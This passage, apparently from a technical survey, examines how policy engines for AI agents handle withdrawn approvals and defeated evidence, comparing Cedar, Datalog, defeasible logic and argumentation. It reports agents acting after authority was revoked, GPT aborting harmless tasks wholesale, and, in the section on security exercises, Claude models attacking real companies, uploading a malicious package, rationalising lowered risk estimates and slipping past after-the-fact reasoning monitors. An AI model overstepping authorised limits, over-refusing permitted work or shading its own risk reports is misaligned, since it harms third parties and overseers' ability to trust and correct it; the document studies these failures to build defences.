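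The stronger models almost always respected a defeater they were told about, but most did not reliably check for one. GPT used the status tool after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12. No tool could reveal a withdrawn approval in the first column's runs, so those results are partly unfair to the models. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the agent's ordinary tools, and GPT still completed 8 of those 14 tasks without authority and Sonnet 9.

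Ordinary measures of success can hide this problem. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and revoked the agent's authority just before its first change. Every model except Qwen completed all three tasks anyway. These models received full marks because the benchmark scores only the final state of the database.

### Enforcing the check

To compare places to put the enforcement check, Santos-Grueiro built three services and ran each through four authorized and four unauthorized cases under four setups. With no check, all 12 unauthorized changes went through. Rechecking the record just before the change still let nine through. The two designs that checked the justification in the same step as the change stopped all 12. All four setups allowed the 12 authorized changes, including those where one approval had lapsed but another was still valid.

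Another 300 runs kept approvals and tickets in separate services. Checking only the ticket's version missed every withdrawn approval, because withdrawing an approval didn't change the ticket. Rechecking both services caught approvals withdrawn before the recheck but missed those withdrawn between the recheck and the change.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the protected services enforced the same rule that defined an unauthorized change. The tests are more informative about what weaker checks miss. They also show that a better model would not always help. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then run the approved action without rechecking anything. In 23 runs where something changed during this pause, it made 28 unauthorized changes, and the model had no chance to intervene. With the added check, the system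 refused all 28.

In another test, coding agents fixed software bugs and then lost approval to publish to the live product. They still had separate approval to publish to a test site, which their instructions named as the fallback. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live product anyway in all 12 runs where the publishing service checked only the software version. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked every such attempt, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to the test site instead.

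As with tests, defining a change too broadly makes good evidence look stale. Santos-Grueiro tried nine harmless cases, such as withdrawing the approval for a different action. The protected designs refused all nine when approvals depended on a counter for the whole service, but allowed all nine when each approval depended only on facts about its own action.

The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. But if approvals and records are in different services, the approval service has to issue a short-lived, single-use reservation that the other service can accept. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so a stale approval can still take effect until the reservation expires.

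### Deny, allow or review

Losing the evidence for an action is not a finding against it. Cho and Gupta express the difference with three verdicts:

- "Deny" applies if there is a hard prohibition.
- "Allow" applies if there is no prohibition, the admissible evidence meets the policy's requirements, and no unacceptable uncertainty remains.
- "Test or review" applies in every other case.

This separates Pollock's two kinds of defeater well. A rebutting defeater can be written as a prohibition, which leads to "deny", while an undercutting defeater removes an item from the admissible evidence. The action can then go ahead if the remaining evidence is sufficient, and otherwise it goes to review. But this works only if the policy accepts either a valid photo or a manager's approval as enough for a refund.

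*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording the reasons behind an agent's decisions. Its flood-rescue example, an illustration with invented numbers, shows the same separation. A forecasting model gives a plan to send a boat through the North Channel a 0.92 chance of success, but the conditions are unlike those the model can reliably predict. This undercuts the forecast, so the verdict is "defer", with a request for a drone to inspect the channel. The drone finds an obstruction, a rebutting defeater, and the verdict becomes "reject".

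TRACE's "defeaters" field holds exceptions to a rule, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. Pollock's undercutting defeaters go in a separate graph of which arguments attack which, so a program that looked for undercutters only in the "defeaters" field could miss them.

A policy engine can decide whether a tool runs with only two verdicts, allow and deny. A service that uses commit-time authorization either makes the change or refuses, and it still handles independent grounds correctly. An undercut ground must contribute nothing to the decision, rather than a "deny" that overrides the other grounds.

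The third verdict helps the agent decide what to do next. In another study by Santos-Grueiro, models could only commit an action or abort it, and could not ask for a further check. In 54 harmless cases GPT aborted every time, citing a need to revalidate the evidence. An agent that receives a plain "deny" also can't tell whether it can still finish the task. In the service tasks, 42 of the 108 protected runs with a change left the agent a legitimate way to finish, for example by rereading an updated record. In the other 66, the agent had lost its authority with no replacement and should have stopped.

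Even "review" can be too vague. Hsu and colleagues add the outcome "unprovable" for cases where something has changed and the new content is unavailable. Suppose an agent has verified a program's prices for ordinary and VIP customers, and a supplier then changes the VIP price without providing the new one. The check on the ordinary price still counts, but retesting cannot confirm the VIP price. Their system withdraws the claim that the VIP price is correct but keeps the last verified value in the program, because losing the proof is not a reason to delete working code.

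They tested the approach in 42 sessions across seven generated projects, in which agents had to classify old claims as unaffected, affected or unprovable. In all seven projects, a smaller Claude model, Haiku, did better with their memory system than with written notes or no memory. The larger Sonnet made no mistakes with it, but often did so well without it that the comparison was inconclusive.

### An evidence graph that only grows

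*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine that makes it hard to withdraw evidence. A language model turns a task into structured permissions and labels, which a program converts into a graph. Before each action, an SMT solver checks the graph against the policy. This check covers only what has happened in a single session, unlike AWS's analysis of Cedar policies.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed instruction files that developers had written for coding agents on GitHub. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about the order of steps, such as not committing code before running tests. FAVA can express that rule as

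allow(commit) only if tests_passed.

The condition is true if the graph contains an earlier observation that the tests passed. New events can add to the graph but can't remove anything from it. If an agent runs the tests, edits the code and then commits it, the old observation is still in the graph, so the condition is still true. The edit should undercut the test result, but Zhang and colleagues describe no way for it to do so.

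A policy can avoid this problem, even as the graph grows, by requiring a passing test for the version that the agent wants to commit. "The tests passed on version 12" remains true after someone creates version 13, but it doesn't meet that requirement for version 13. FORGE's rule about security scans works this way, and Dogwood's temporal conditions can require that no edit has followed the test. FAVA's graph records the time or order of events, so it already has some of the information such a rule would need.

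Labels that count against an action are harder to withdraw. Zhang and colleagues guarantee that if FAVA rejects an action, adding more risk labels to the graph cannot make it acceptable. Only a new positive fact, such as a passed test, or a transformation that the policy trusts, such as redacting a secret, can change the result. This protects against an attacker who tries to argue against a warning, but it also preserves mistaken warnings. In one test, an agent wrote an apology that quoted a user's offensive message. FAVA labelled the quotation as new harmful content and blocked the apology. Knowing that the words were quoted undercuts the inference from offensive words to an abusive message, but the policy had no rule that could use this fact.

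FAVA also returns only "allow" or "block". It blocks an action if the solver finds a violation or if the task seems sensitive or ambiguous. In 801 test cases, it blocked 631 of the 638 actions it should have blocked, but allowed only 94 of the 163 harmless ones. On the two sets of tasks described mainly in ordinary language, it allowed 3 of 72. Its overall accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 79.7% for a program that blocked everything.

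Zhang and colleagues chose this strictness so that the system could run without human intervention. But FAVA already distinguishes the two reasons for blocking, because the solver produces a counterexample only when it finds a violation. It could keep blocking actions that have a counterexample and send the ambiguous ones to a person.

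## Leaving the judgement to a language model

FAVA blocked an apology because its policy had no rule for quoted insults. A language model that reads the message can detect that the words are quoted. A capable model given a photo of a broken lamp, its date and the delivery log may conclude that the photo proves nothing, even if nobody at the shop has thought about photo dates. A company could therefore leave undercutting defeaters out of its policy and let a model judge whether the evidence supports the action. The policy would receive only the model's answer, such as "justified", or a score, such as 0.9. Dogwood already accepts conditions on scores from outside classifiers.

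If a language model makes the judgement, nobody has to list the exceptions. But this approach depends on how reliably models detect that evidence no longer supports the conclusion, and a single answer doesn't show the reasons behind it.

### ArgGYM: argument problems with exact answers

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems in ASPIC+. A generator invents premises, rules and preferences with meaningless names such as "ko9", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A program then computes which claims stand, and the generator discards any problem that lacks the kind of conflict the task needs. A second, independently written program gave the same results in all 11,400 cases that the researchers compared.

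The benchmark has 1,440 problems, 120 for each of 12 tasks. Four tasks are close to what a judge of an agent's evidence would have to do:

- Formalization: turn an English description into premises, rules and preferences.
- Status: decide whether each of several claims is justified, overruled or undecided.
- Update: work out which claims change status when the theory changes.
- Diagnosis: find every point where the support for a claim fails, and say whether the attack is undermining, undercutting or rebutting.

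Some diagnosis problems also involve explaining why a defeater still holds even though something attacks it. In the refund case, the clock reset may have happened to a different camera, so the defeater based on the photo's date would still hold.

Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models from five families. The table shows how often some of them fully solved a problem, each at its best reasoning setting.

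| Model | All 12 tasks | Formalization | Status | Update | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 99.2% | 61.7% | 86.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 97.5% | 32.5% | 64.2% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 67.5% | 34.2% | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 14.2% | 15.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

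The tests included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary ones, so they don't show what the strongest models can do. The scoring is also stricter than a policy needs, because one wrong claim fails a whole status problem, while a refund depends on a single claim. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 97.1 out of 100 on the status problems and DeepSeek scored 89.7.

A closer analysis covered 20 model configurations, not including Gemini. Accuracy fell with longer chains of reasoning in 19 of them, and on claims whose correct status was "undecided" in 16. The dispute between the shop's log and the courier's log, which leaves the photo undecided, is the kind of case where most of them did worse.

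The diagnosis score combines all three kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether undercutting is harder to recognize than rebutting. The effect of preferences is clearer. Half the problems compare arguments by their last defeasible rules ("last link"), and the other half also use earlier rules and premises ("weakest link"). Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. The two halves contain different problems, which may explain part of the gap. But a small Qwen model solved 16.7% of a set of 60 weakest-link status problems and 26.7% of the same problems under the last-link rule. In ASPIC+, an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the preferences, so expressing exceptions as undercutters might spare a model some of this difficulty.

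Gemini 3.1 Pro turned 97.5% of the descriptions into correct theories but got every status right in only 32.5% of the status problems. An ordinary program can compute the statuses, so a policy could use a model just to translate the descriptions. However, the benchmark's descriptions come from sentence templates and state every rule, whereas a real photo doesn't come with a description of what would undercut it.

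Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on fresh problems. Its success rate on unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came on tasks where it had to change a theory to produce a wanted result, such as making a claim fail. Success on those tasks rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, while success on the analysis tasks rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. This was one training run on one small model, but if the pattern is general, such training could make an agent better at building a case for an action than at judging whether the case holds. On a separate test, Belief-R, the model almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence called for it, either before or after training.

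### Security exercises on the real internet

Claude models failed to revise a conclusion in a much more serious setting in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes four incidents. Each began as an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them, and they entered real organizations' systems. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

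The models reasoned that the exercise had no internet access, so any system they could reach was part of it. That inference would be reasonable in a sealed environment, but signs of the real internet undercut it. If the network leads to the whole internet, being able to reach a system is no reason to think it belongs to the exercise, though its owner might still have agreed to take part. The same signs rebut the narrower claim that the system is simulated.

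Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It went ahead with the attack because the company was reachable and shared the fictional target's name, and it almost never questioned whether this made the company a permitted target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model proceeded significantly less often.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that this internet was a replica. It later recognized a real company's name and stopped attacking. Its stopping may have been luck, because in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

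Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation, and when security scanners installed the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

Researchers showed each result to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the run, to see how the models had weighed the evidence. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but in its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly done so for only about 1%. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was testing the internet. So the models could recognize the evidence, but they interpreted it differently once they were pursuing a plan.

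Recognizing that a target might be real was not enough to stop Mythos 5. When researchers changed one result so that it looked more real, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted against outside systems about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route every time. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task made the model stop in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier.

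Anthropic calls these failures biased reasoning and recklessness, and found that newer models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

A separate model could act as the judge, since it would have no plan of its own to defend. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour. But another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A judge should therefore see the evidence without the agent's explanation, or at least reach a verdict before reading it.

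### A list of permitted targets

A much simpler policy could have prevented these attacks. The organizers of an exercise know which machines they have set up, so they can list them and permit connections to nothing else:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Connect", resource)
when { resource in TargetGroup::"exerciseMachines" };
```

No permit covers a real company's server, so the server is off limits no matter how convincing the argument that it is simulated. The policy needs no undercutter because it never relies on the inference that a reachable server is part of the exercise.

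The network itself has to enforce the list of permitted machines. The research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so an engine that checked only the agent's own tool calls would have found connections to permitted machines. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Isolation is not always an option. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorized actions there too. A list of permitted sites could still have limited which ones the model contacted, unless the test required sites that nobody could name in advance.

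A list can also go out of date. The research model's original target shut down automatically after 24 hours. If a cloud provider then gave the same address to another customer, the entry on the list would no longer be a good reason to allow the connection. But an expiry time on the entry would handle this, and that is an ordinary condition.

These incidents therefore count against the need for undercutters in a policy, at least where someone can list the permitted actions beforehand. A shop can't list its permitted refunds beforehand because it doesn't know which lamps will arrive broken, so it has to rely on evidence that may be unreliable.

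### What a single probability leaves out

Suppose the shop asks a model for the probability that the lamp arrived broken and pays the refund if the answer is at least 75%. Before any evidence, the model's probability is 20%. A genuine photo of damage is 16 times as likely if the lamp arrived broken as if it arrived whole, so it raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

The probability can fall back to 20% in two ways:

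- The photo turns out to predate delivery. It no longer supports anything, and the odds return to 1:4.
- The photo is good, but the courier has an equally good photo of the lamp arriving whole. This divides the odds by 16, which also gives 1:4.

The early date undercuts the customer's photo, while the courier's photo rebuts the conclusion. The shop sees the same 20% and refuses the refund in both cases, but it needs new evidence in the first case and a person to find out which photo is right in the second.

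New information also affects the two cases differently. If the camera's clock turns out to have reset, the first probability should go back to 80% and the second should stay at 20%. An engine that has stored only the number has no basis for treating them differently. It would have to send all the evidence to the model again, and the answer might change for unrelated reasons.

A model under pressure to finish a task can also adjust its probability estimate to suit the action. In a replay of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic's researchers asked the model how likely it was that the target was a real outside system, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. Across all cases where Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% and stopped or scaled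 back its actions in only 7%.

### Weisberg's problem for Bayesian updating

Better probabilities might not solve the problem either. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) that the standard Bayesian rules for updating beliefs mishandle undercutting. His argument concerns beliefs that come from experience, but it applies just as well to a program that receives a score from an image classifier.

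The simplest Bayesian rule treats evidence as certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. If an experience changes the probability of B to q, the new probability of any other statement A is

P′(A) = q · P(A | B) + (1 − q) · P(A | ¬B).

The experience changes how likely B is, but not how likely A is given B or given not-B. Philosophers call this property rigidity.

Let B mean that the lamp arrived broken and U that the photo predates delivery. Suppose that P(B) is 20%, P(U) is 10%, and the two are independent, since an early date is no reason by itself to think that the lamp arrived whole. A classifier looks at the photo and the probability of B rises to 80%. Jeffrey's rule multiplies both "broken" cases by 4 and divides both "whole" cases by 4:

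| | Before the photo | After the classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, photo predates delivery | 2% | 8% |
| Broken, photo does not | 18% | 72% |
| Whole, photo predates delivery | 8% | 2% |
| Whole, photo does not | 72% | 18% |

Now the shop checks the metadata and learns U. Only the first and third rows remain possible, so the probability that the lamp arrived broken is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. The early date has made no difference, although it should have returned the probability to 20%.

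This does not depend on the numbers. If B and U are independent before the update, Jeffrey's rule gives P′(B ∧ U) = q · P(U) and P′(U) = P(U), so P′(B | U) is still q. The rule preserves independence, but a photo should make B and U dependent, because the date matters to the conclusion once it rests on the photo.

The most natural reply is to update on the evidence instead of the conclusion. The program would add the statement "the photo shows damage" and condition on it. A photo that predates delivery is equally likely to show damage whether the lamp arrived broken or whole, so learning the date returns the probability to 20%. Weisberg doubts that this works for experience in general, because our beliefs about how things appear to us can also depend on background beliefs and be doubted.

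Another reply is to keep Jeffrey's rule but apply it to all four rows of the table at once. This can give the right result, but the rule doesn't supply the four new probabilities. Someone has to work out beforehand how the photo's date affects what the photo shows, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* (2014), proposes a different rule, under which what a person learns from an experience depends on which background theory is true. In the refund case, if the photo is recent, the shop learns from it that the lamp arrived broken. If the photo is old, the shop learns nothing from it about the lamp's arrival.

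In *Updating, Undermining, and Independence* (2015), Weisberg extends the argument to two other formal theories of belief, Dempster–Shafer theory and ranking theory, and rejects several Bayesian solutions. Whether or not the first reply works for human experience, it seems good enough for a refund program, which receives its evidence as recorded statements. The program then needs a record of the photo and of what the photo's value as evidence depends on, not just a score for "damage", and a policy with undercutters needs much the same information.

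### Translating instructions into Cedar

A company can also use a model's judgement once, when writing the policy, rather than every time an agent acts. The model translates written instructions into Cedar, people or programs check the result, and the engine then applies fixed rules. When translating, the model can omit an exception or attach it to the wrong rule.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of such translations on 200 written requirements, each paired with a correct Cedar policy. A solver checked whether the translated policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one. When the model GPT-6-Luna wrote the policies directly, 132 of the 200 matched (66%). When the same model worked inside the AutoCedar system, 178 matched (89%).

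AutoCedar first has the model break the instructions into small conditions, which a person or another model approves one at a time. It then calculates "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and usually "ceilings", which limit what the policy may allow. The model writes a policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against these limits. If the policy fails, the model gets feedback on whether to tighten or loosen it, usually with an example of a request that the policy decides wrongly.

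The system also records whether each condition applies to only one of the permissions for an action or to all of them. In an example about sharing music, one permission lets band members download a track and another lets the producer do so, but nobody may download an embargoed track. Band membership is a condition of the first permission only, while the embargo restricts both.

The refund policy needs this distinction. If the photo's date is recorded as affecting only the photo, the floor for approved refunds includes one where the manager has approved and the photo predates delivery. A policy with the date in a forbid rule denies that refund, so it fails the check, and the failure shows the model that it must loosen the policy. If the record is right, AutoCedar automatically generates the question that an author of plain Cedar had to think of.

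AutoCedar finished with a wrong policy in 19 cases, and each time the error was in the limits themselves. In 16 of these cases, the limits required the policy to allow requests that it should have denied. A lost exception would cause this, but so would any other missing condition, and Vatsa and colleagues don't say how many of these errors involved exceptions. Three other runs did not finish.

A language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, so they are probably clearer than ordinary company documents. Of 316 requests from three real sets of requirements, AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

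In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe a similar system with less specific checks. Cedar's tools check for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model judges whether the policy matches the instructions. They tested the system on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had encoded 23 of those rules by hand, and the automatic translation covered more than that.

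The main results are block rates, which don't show whether exceptions survived translation. In the ordinary tasks, the policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change, so many of the blocks may have been correct. But a policy that had lost every exception and blocked every change would have had an even higher block rate. To find out whether exceptions survive, researchers would have to test actions that are allowed only because of an exception, such as a refund for a photo from a camera whose clock had reset.

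## What each encoding can express and what it costs

Someone has to choose a language for the policy, whether a person or a model writes it. We can compare the candidate languages using the refund for the broken lamp, because each has to handle the same four situations.

In the table, "directly" means the author can put the new circumstance in a separate rule without changing the existing ones. "Rewriting" means the author has to edit an existing rule, add helper statements or work out the result in advance.

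| Encoding | The date undercuts the photo | A manager has also approved | The camera's clock had reset | Each log reports tampering with the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | rewriting | directly | rewriting | rewriting |
| Dogwood | rewriting | directly | rewriting | rewriting |
| Stratified Datalog | directly | directly | rewriting | rewriting |
| Defeasible logic | rewriting | directly | rewriting | rewriting |
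| ASPIC+ with the grounded extension | directly | directly | directly | directly |
| Side-claims | rewriting | directly | rewriting | directly |

With enough work, an author can get all four verdicts right in any of these languages, since no entry is "not at all". But if a session can produce any number of tampering reports about one another, no stratified Datalog policy handles every such session. Cedar and Dogwood have no recursive rules, so they can't do better.

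Some of the rewriting is easy to get wrong. In defeasible logic, the two logs need these rules, along with a default that the photo counts:

```
⇒ shopLogCounts
⇒ courierLogCounts
shopReport, shopLogCounts            ⇝ ¬courierLogCounts
courierReport, courierLogCounts      ⇝ ¬shopLogCounts
photoPredatesDelivery, shopLogCounts ⇝ ¬photoCounts
```

The logic can prove that the shop's log counts only by first showing that the courier's log doesn't, and vice versa. It can do neither, so it never proves that the photo counts, and the shop correctly withholds the refund. But if the author forgets that a report counts only if its log does, and leaves out the second premise of each report, both logs stop counting. The argument from the date then fails along with the shop's log, and the shop pays the refund.

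The reset clock is difficult to handle with side-claims. If the side-claim is "the photo was taken after delivery", the reset doesn't help the customer, because it removes the evidence of an early date without supplying evidence of a later one. The author has to word the side-claim as "no working clock dates the photo before delivery" instead.

### Evaluating one request

Speed is rarely a reason to prefer one of these languages. A Cedar engine evaluates each relevant rule separately. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs that evaluation always ends and that rule order never affects the verdict.

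Defeasible logic also takes little computation. Maher (2001), in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, proved that a program can compute every conclusion of a policy without variables in time proportional to the policy's length. When the algorithm proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the premises of all the rules. A rule with no premises left supports its conclusion. When the algorithm finds that a statement is unprovable, it deletes every rule that has that statement as a premise. It deletes each premise at most once, so the total work is proportional to the policy's length.

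Reasoning in most other nonmonotonic logics is computationally harder. According to Maher, deciding whether a conclusion follows from a default theory however its conflicts are resolved is coNP-hard, even when the rules have a very simple form. Defeasible logic avoids this by leaving the conclusions in an unresolved conflict unproved and continuing.

For stratified Datalog, Palumbo and colleagues give a polynomial bound on data complexity, which is how the time needed to evaluate a fixed policy grows with the number of facts. The grounded extension also takes polynomial time to compute, because with n arguments at most n rounds add anything, and each round only requires going through the list of attacks.

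Dung's theory becomes computationally hard under the preferred semantics, which considers every preferred extension. Each extension is a maximal set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together defend every member against attack. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete. Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that deciding whether it belongs to all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder.

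A policy that pays if some preferred extension contains the argument from the photo uses the credulous reasoning that Pollock objected to. Requiring every preferred extension to contain it is more sensible, and sometimes gives a better answer than the grounded extension. Suppose each of the two logs records that the other is unreliable and that the camera was faulty. The photo's date is then unreliable whichever log is right, so every preferred extension contains the argument from the photo. The grounded extension doesn't, because that argument needs one of the logs' arguments to defend it, and the grounded extension contains neither. An engine that uses the grounded extension would hold this refund for a person to check, which seems a minor drawback given that its answers are fast and predictable.

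### Too many arguments

ASPIC+ can also require a lot of computation, because a short policy can produce a huge number of arguments. Suppose the case for a refund takes 20 steps, and the policy has two alternative rules for each step. Those 40 rules can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, so more than a million arguments support the refund. Rules that lead in a circle can even produce infinitely many arguments. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026) excludes such policies by assumption.

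A program can avoid listing the arguments. In the definitions of Diller, Gaggl and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog*, every attack hits either an uncertain premise or a defeasible rule. If the policy has no priorities, it is therefore enough to keep track of which premises and rules stand. The program starts with only the certain facts and strict rules, and repeats three steps:

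1. Derive what follows from the accepted premises and rules, and strike out everything that these conclusions attack.
2. Derive what follows from everything not struck out. These are the conclusions that the remaining attackers can reach.
3. Accept the premises and rules that none of those conclusions attacks.

In the refund case, the program accepts the rule about the camera's clock in the first round, because nothing attacks it. In the second round, it rejects the rule that infers the photo's date from its metadata. Nothing can then attack the rule from the photo to the refund, so the program accepts that rule too. Every step is an ordinary derivation, so the procedure takes polynomial time.

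Variables are a more practical problem. A rule about any photo, any order and any log has three variables, so with 1,000 records it has a billion possible instances. Many ASPIC+ algorithms require the instances to be written out first. Diller and colleagues' program ANGRY uses a Datalog engine to generate only the instances that can affect the result.

Maher's linear bound also applies to the rules once they are written out without variables. In Maher's example, five rules about birds become nine when there are two birds. Reasoning in the defeasible logic of *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) likewise takes linear time without variables and exponential time with them. In a policy engine, using few variables per rule and loading only the records that concern the request can limit the number of written-out rules.

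### Compiling exceptions into plain rules

Maher's algorithm works only on policies without defeaters or priorities, but it can handle the full logic after a translation step. *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* (Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, 2001) proves that a program can translate a defeasible policy into one that contains only strict and defeasible rules and has the same conclusions in the original vocabulary. The theorem requires that priorities don't form a cycle and only rank rules with opposite conclusions.

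A small version of the refund policy shows how this works. Let p mean that the refund is allowed:

```
photo:    photoShowsDamage      ⇒ p
approval: managerApproved       ⇒ p
date:     photoPredatesDelivery ⇝ ¬p
approval > date
```

The translation first removes the defeater by adding two new statements, p⁺ and p⁻:

```
photo⁺:    photoShowsDamage      ⇒ p⁺
photo⁻:    photoShowsDamage      ⇒ ¬p⁻
photo:     p⁺                    ⇒ p
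approval⁺: managerApproved       ⇒ p⁺
approval⁻: managerApproved       ⇒ ¬p⁻
approval:  p⁺                    ⇒ p
date:      photoPredatesDelivery ⇒ ¬p⁺
approval⁺ > date
```

The statement p⁺ is now a link between the evidence and the refund. An ordinary rule about the date can break this link, but it can't establish that the refund is forbidden, because no rule leads from ¬p⁺ to ¬p. The statement p⁻ is the corresponding link for ¬p, and would matter only if the policy had rules against refunds.

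The second step removes the priority. For each rule r it adds a statement inf(r), meaning that a stronger rule overrules r. For the approval and the date, the result is:

```
managerApproved       ⇒ ¬inf(approval⁺)
¬inf(approval⁺)       ⇒ p⁺
photoPredatesDelivery ⇒ ¬inf(date)
¬inf(date)            ⇒ ¬p⁺
¬inf(approval⁺)       ⇒ inf(date)
```

If the manager has approved, the last rule supports inf(date) while the third supports ¬inf(date). Neither rule overrides the other, so the logic can't prove ¬inf(date), and the date no longer counts against p⁺. The refund goes ahead, as it did under the original priority.

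The full translation contains two copies of this construction because defeaters and ordinary rules need slightly different treatment. It turns the original three rules and one priority into 30 rules. In general, putting the policy into a standard form multiplies its length by at most three, handling the defeaters by at most three, and handling the priorities by at most four. The translated policy is therefore at most 36 times as long as the original, so its length grows at most linearly.

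The same translation works for the version of the policy in which the date attacks only "photoCounts". So a genuine undercutter can also be compiled into plain rules, and special notation for exceptions doesn't add to the verdicts that can be derived in defeasible logic. But the compiled policy is much harder to read and change.

### What the compiled policy loses

Suppose a colleague who sees only the compiled policy adds a rule that a courier's damage report justifies a refund:

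```
courierReport ⇒ p
```

In the original policy, the date would block this refund as well, because the defeater opposes p whatever the argument for it. In the compiled policy, the date opposes only p⁺. The new rule bypasses p⁺, and the shop pays. (An early photo date shouldn't block a refund based on a courier's report anyway, but the translation is supposed to preserve the policy's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.)

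Antoniou and colleagues call a translation modular if translating only part of a policy preserves the policy's conclusions. They prove that no modular translation can remove defeaters. To stop other rules from proving ¬p, the rules that replace a defeater must include one that supports p. But if nothing opposes p, that rule proves p by itself, which a defeater never does.

Priorities cause a similar problem if one part of the policy contains two conflicting rules and another part ranks them. But if each priority is in the same part as the rules it ranks, policies in the standard form have a modular translation.

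Removing defeaters does have a weaker property that Antoniou et al. call incrementality, which means a compiler can translate each part separately and join the results. The colleague's rule causes no trouble if it is compiled too. A company could therefore let people write exceptions in a readable language and compile them for the engine, provided nobody edits the compiled rules by hand.

### When one logic can replace another

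Reproducing a policy's current verdicts is too weak a test of what a language can express. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (Maher 2012) compares four logics that differ in whether they allow team defeat and whether they block or propagate ambiguity. Any of the four can reproduce the conclusions of a policy written in any other, because a translator can work out the conclusions first and then write them down as facts and trivial rules. An author who resolves the dispute between the logs beforehand and gives Cedar the result is doing something similar.

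Maher requires that a translation between logics still work when someone adds facts, and that it be of polynomial size. Without the size limit, a translator could list the right answer for every possible set of facts. By this test, team defeat makes no difference to what a logic can express. The versions with and without it can each imitate the other, though the translation can grow with the square of the policy's length.

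The result is different for ambiguity if people may also add rules. Suppose a policy contains conflicting evidence about whether the photo predates delivery. Someone later adds three rules: one gives more evidence that it does, one states that photos count by default, and one states that an early photo doesn't count. As with the conflicting delivery dates, the photo then counts under ambiguity blocking but not under ambiguity propagation.

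Maher proves that no rewriting of the original policy can make one logic simulate the other here. The original policy doesn't mention whether photos count, so it can't affect later rules about that. Maher leaves open whether a translation exists if people add only facts.

A company that expects to add exceptions later should therefore decide at the start how its engine will handle disputed exceptions. Speed need not affect the choice, because all four logics have linear complexity.

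### Proving things about a policy

The languages differ much more in how well a program can analyse a policy over all possible requests. Disselkoen and colleagues describe Cedar's translation for a solver as sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that a comparison of two policies misses no real difference, and completeness means that it raises no false alarms. Torlak later proved both properties in Lean. Decidability means that a solver can always reach an answer, given enough time.

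No such method exists for recursive Datalog in general. Oded Shmueli proved in 1987 that no program can decide, for every pair of recursive Datalog policies, whether one covers everything that the other does. The reason is that Datalog rules can imitate a grammar. These two rules find chains of edits followed by an equal number of tests:

```
Paired(x, y) :- Edit(x, u), Test(u, y).
Paired(x, y) :- Edit(x, u), Paired(u, v), Test(v, y).
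```

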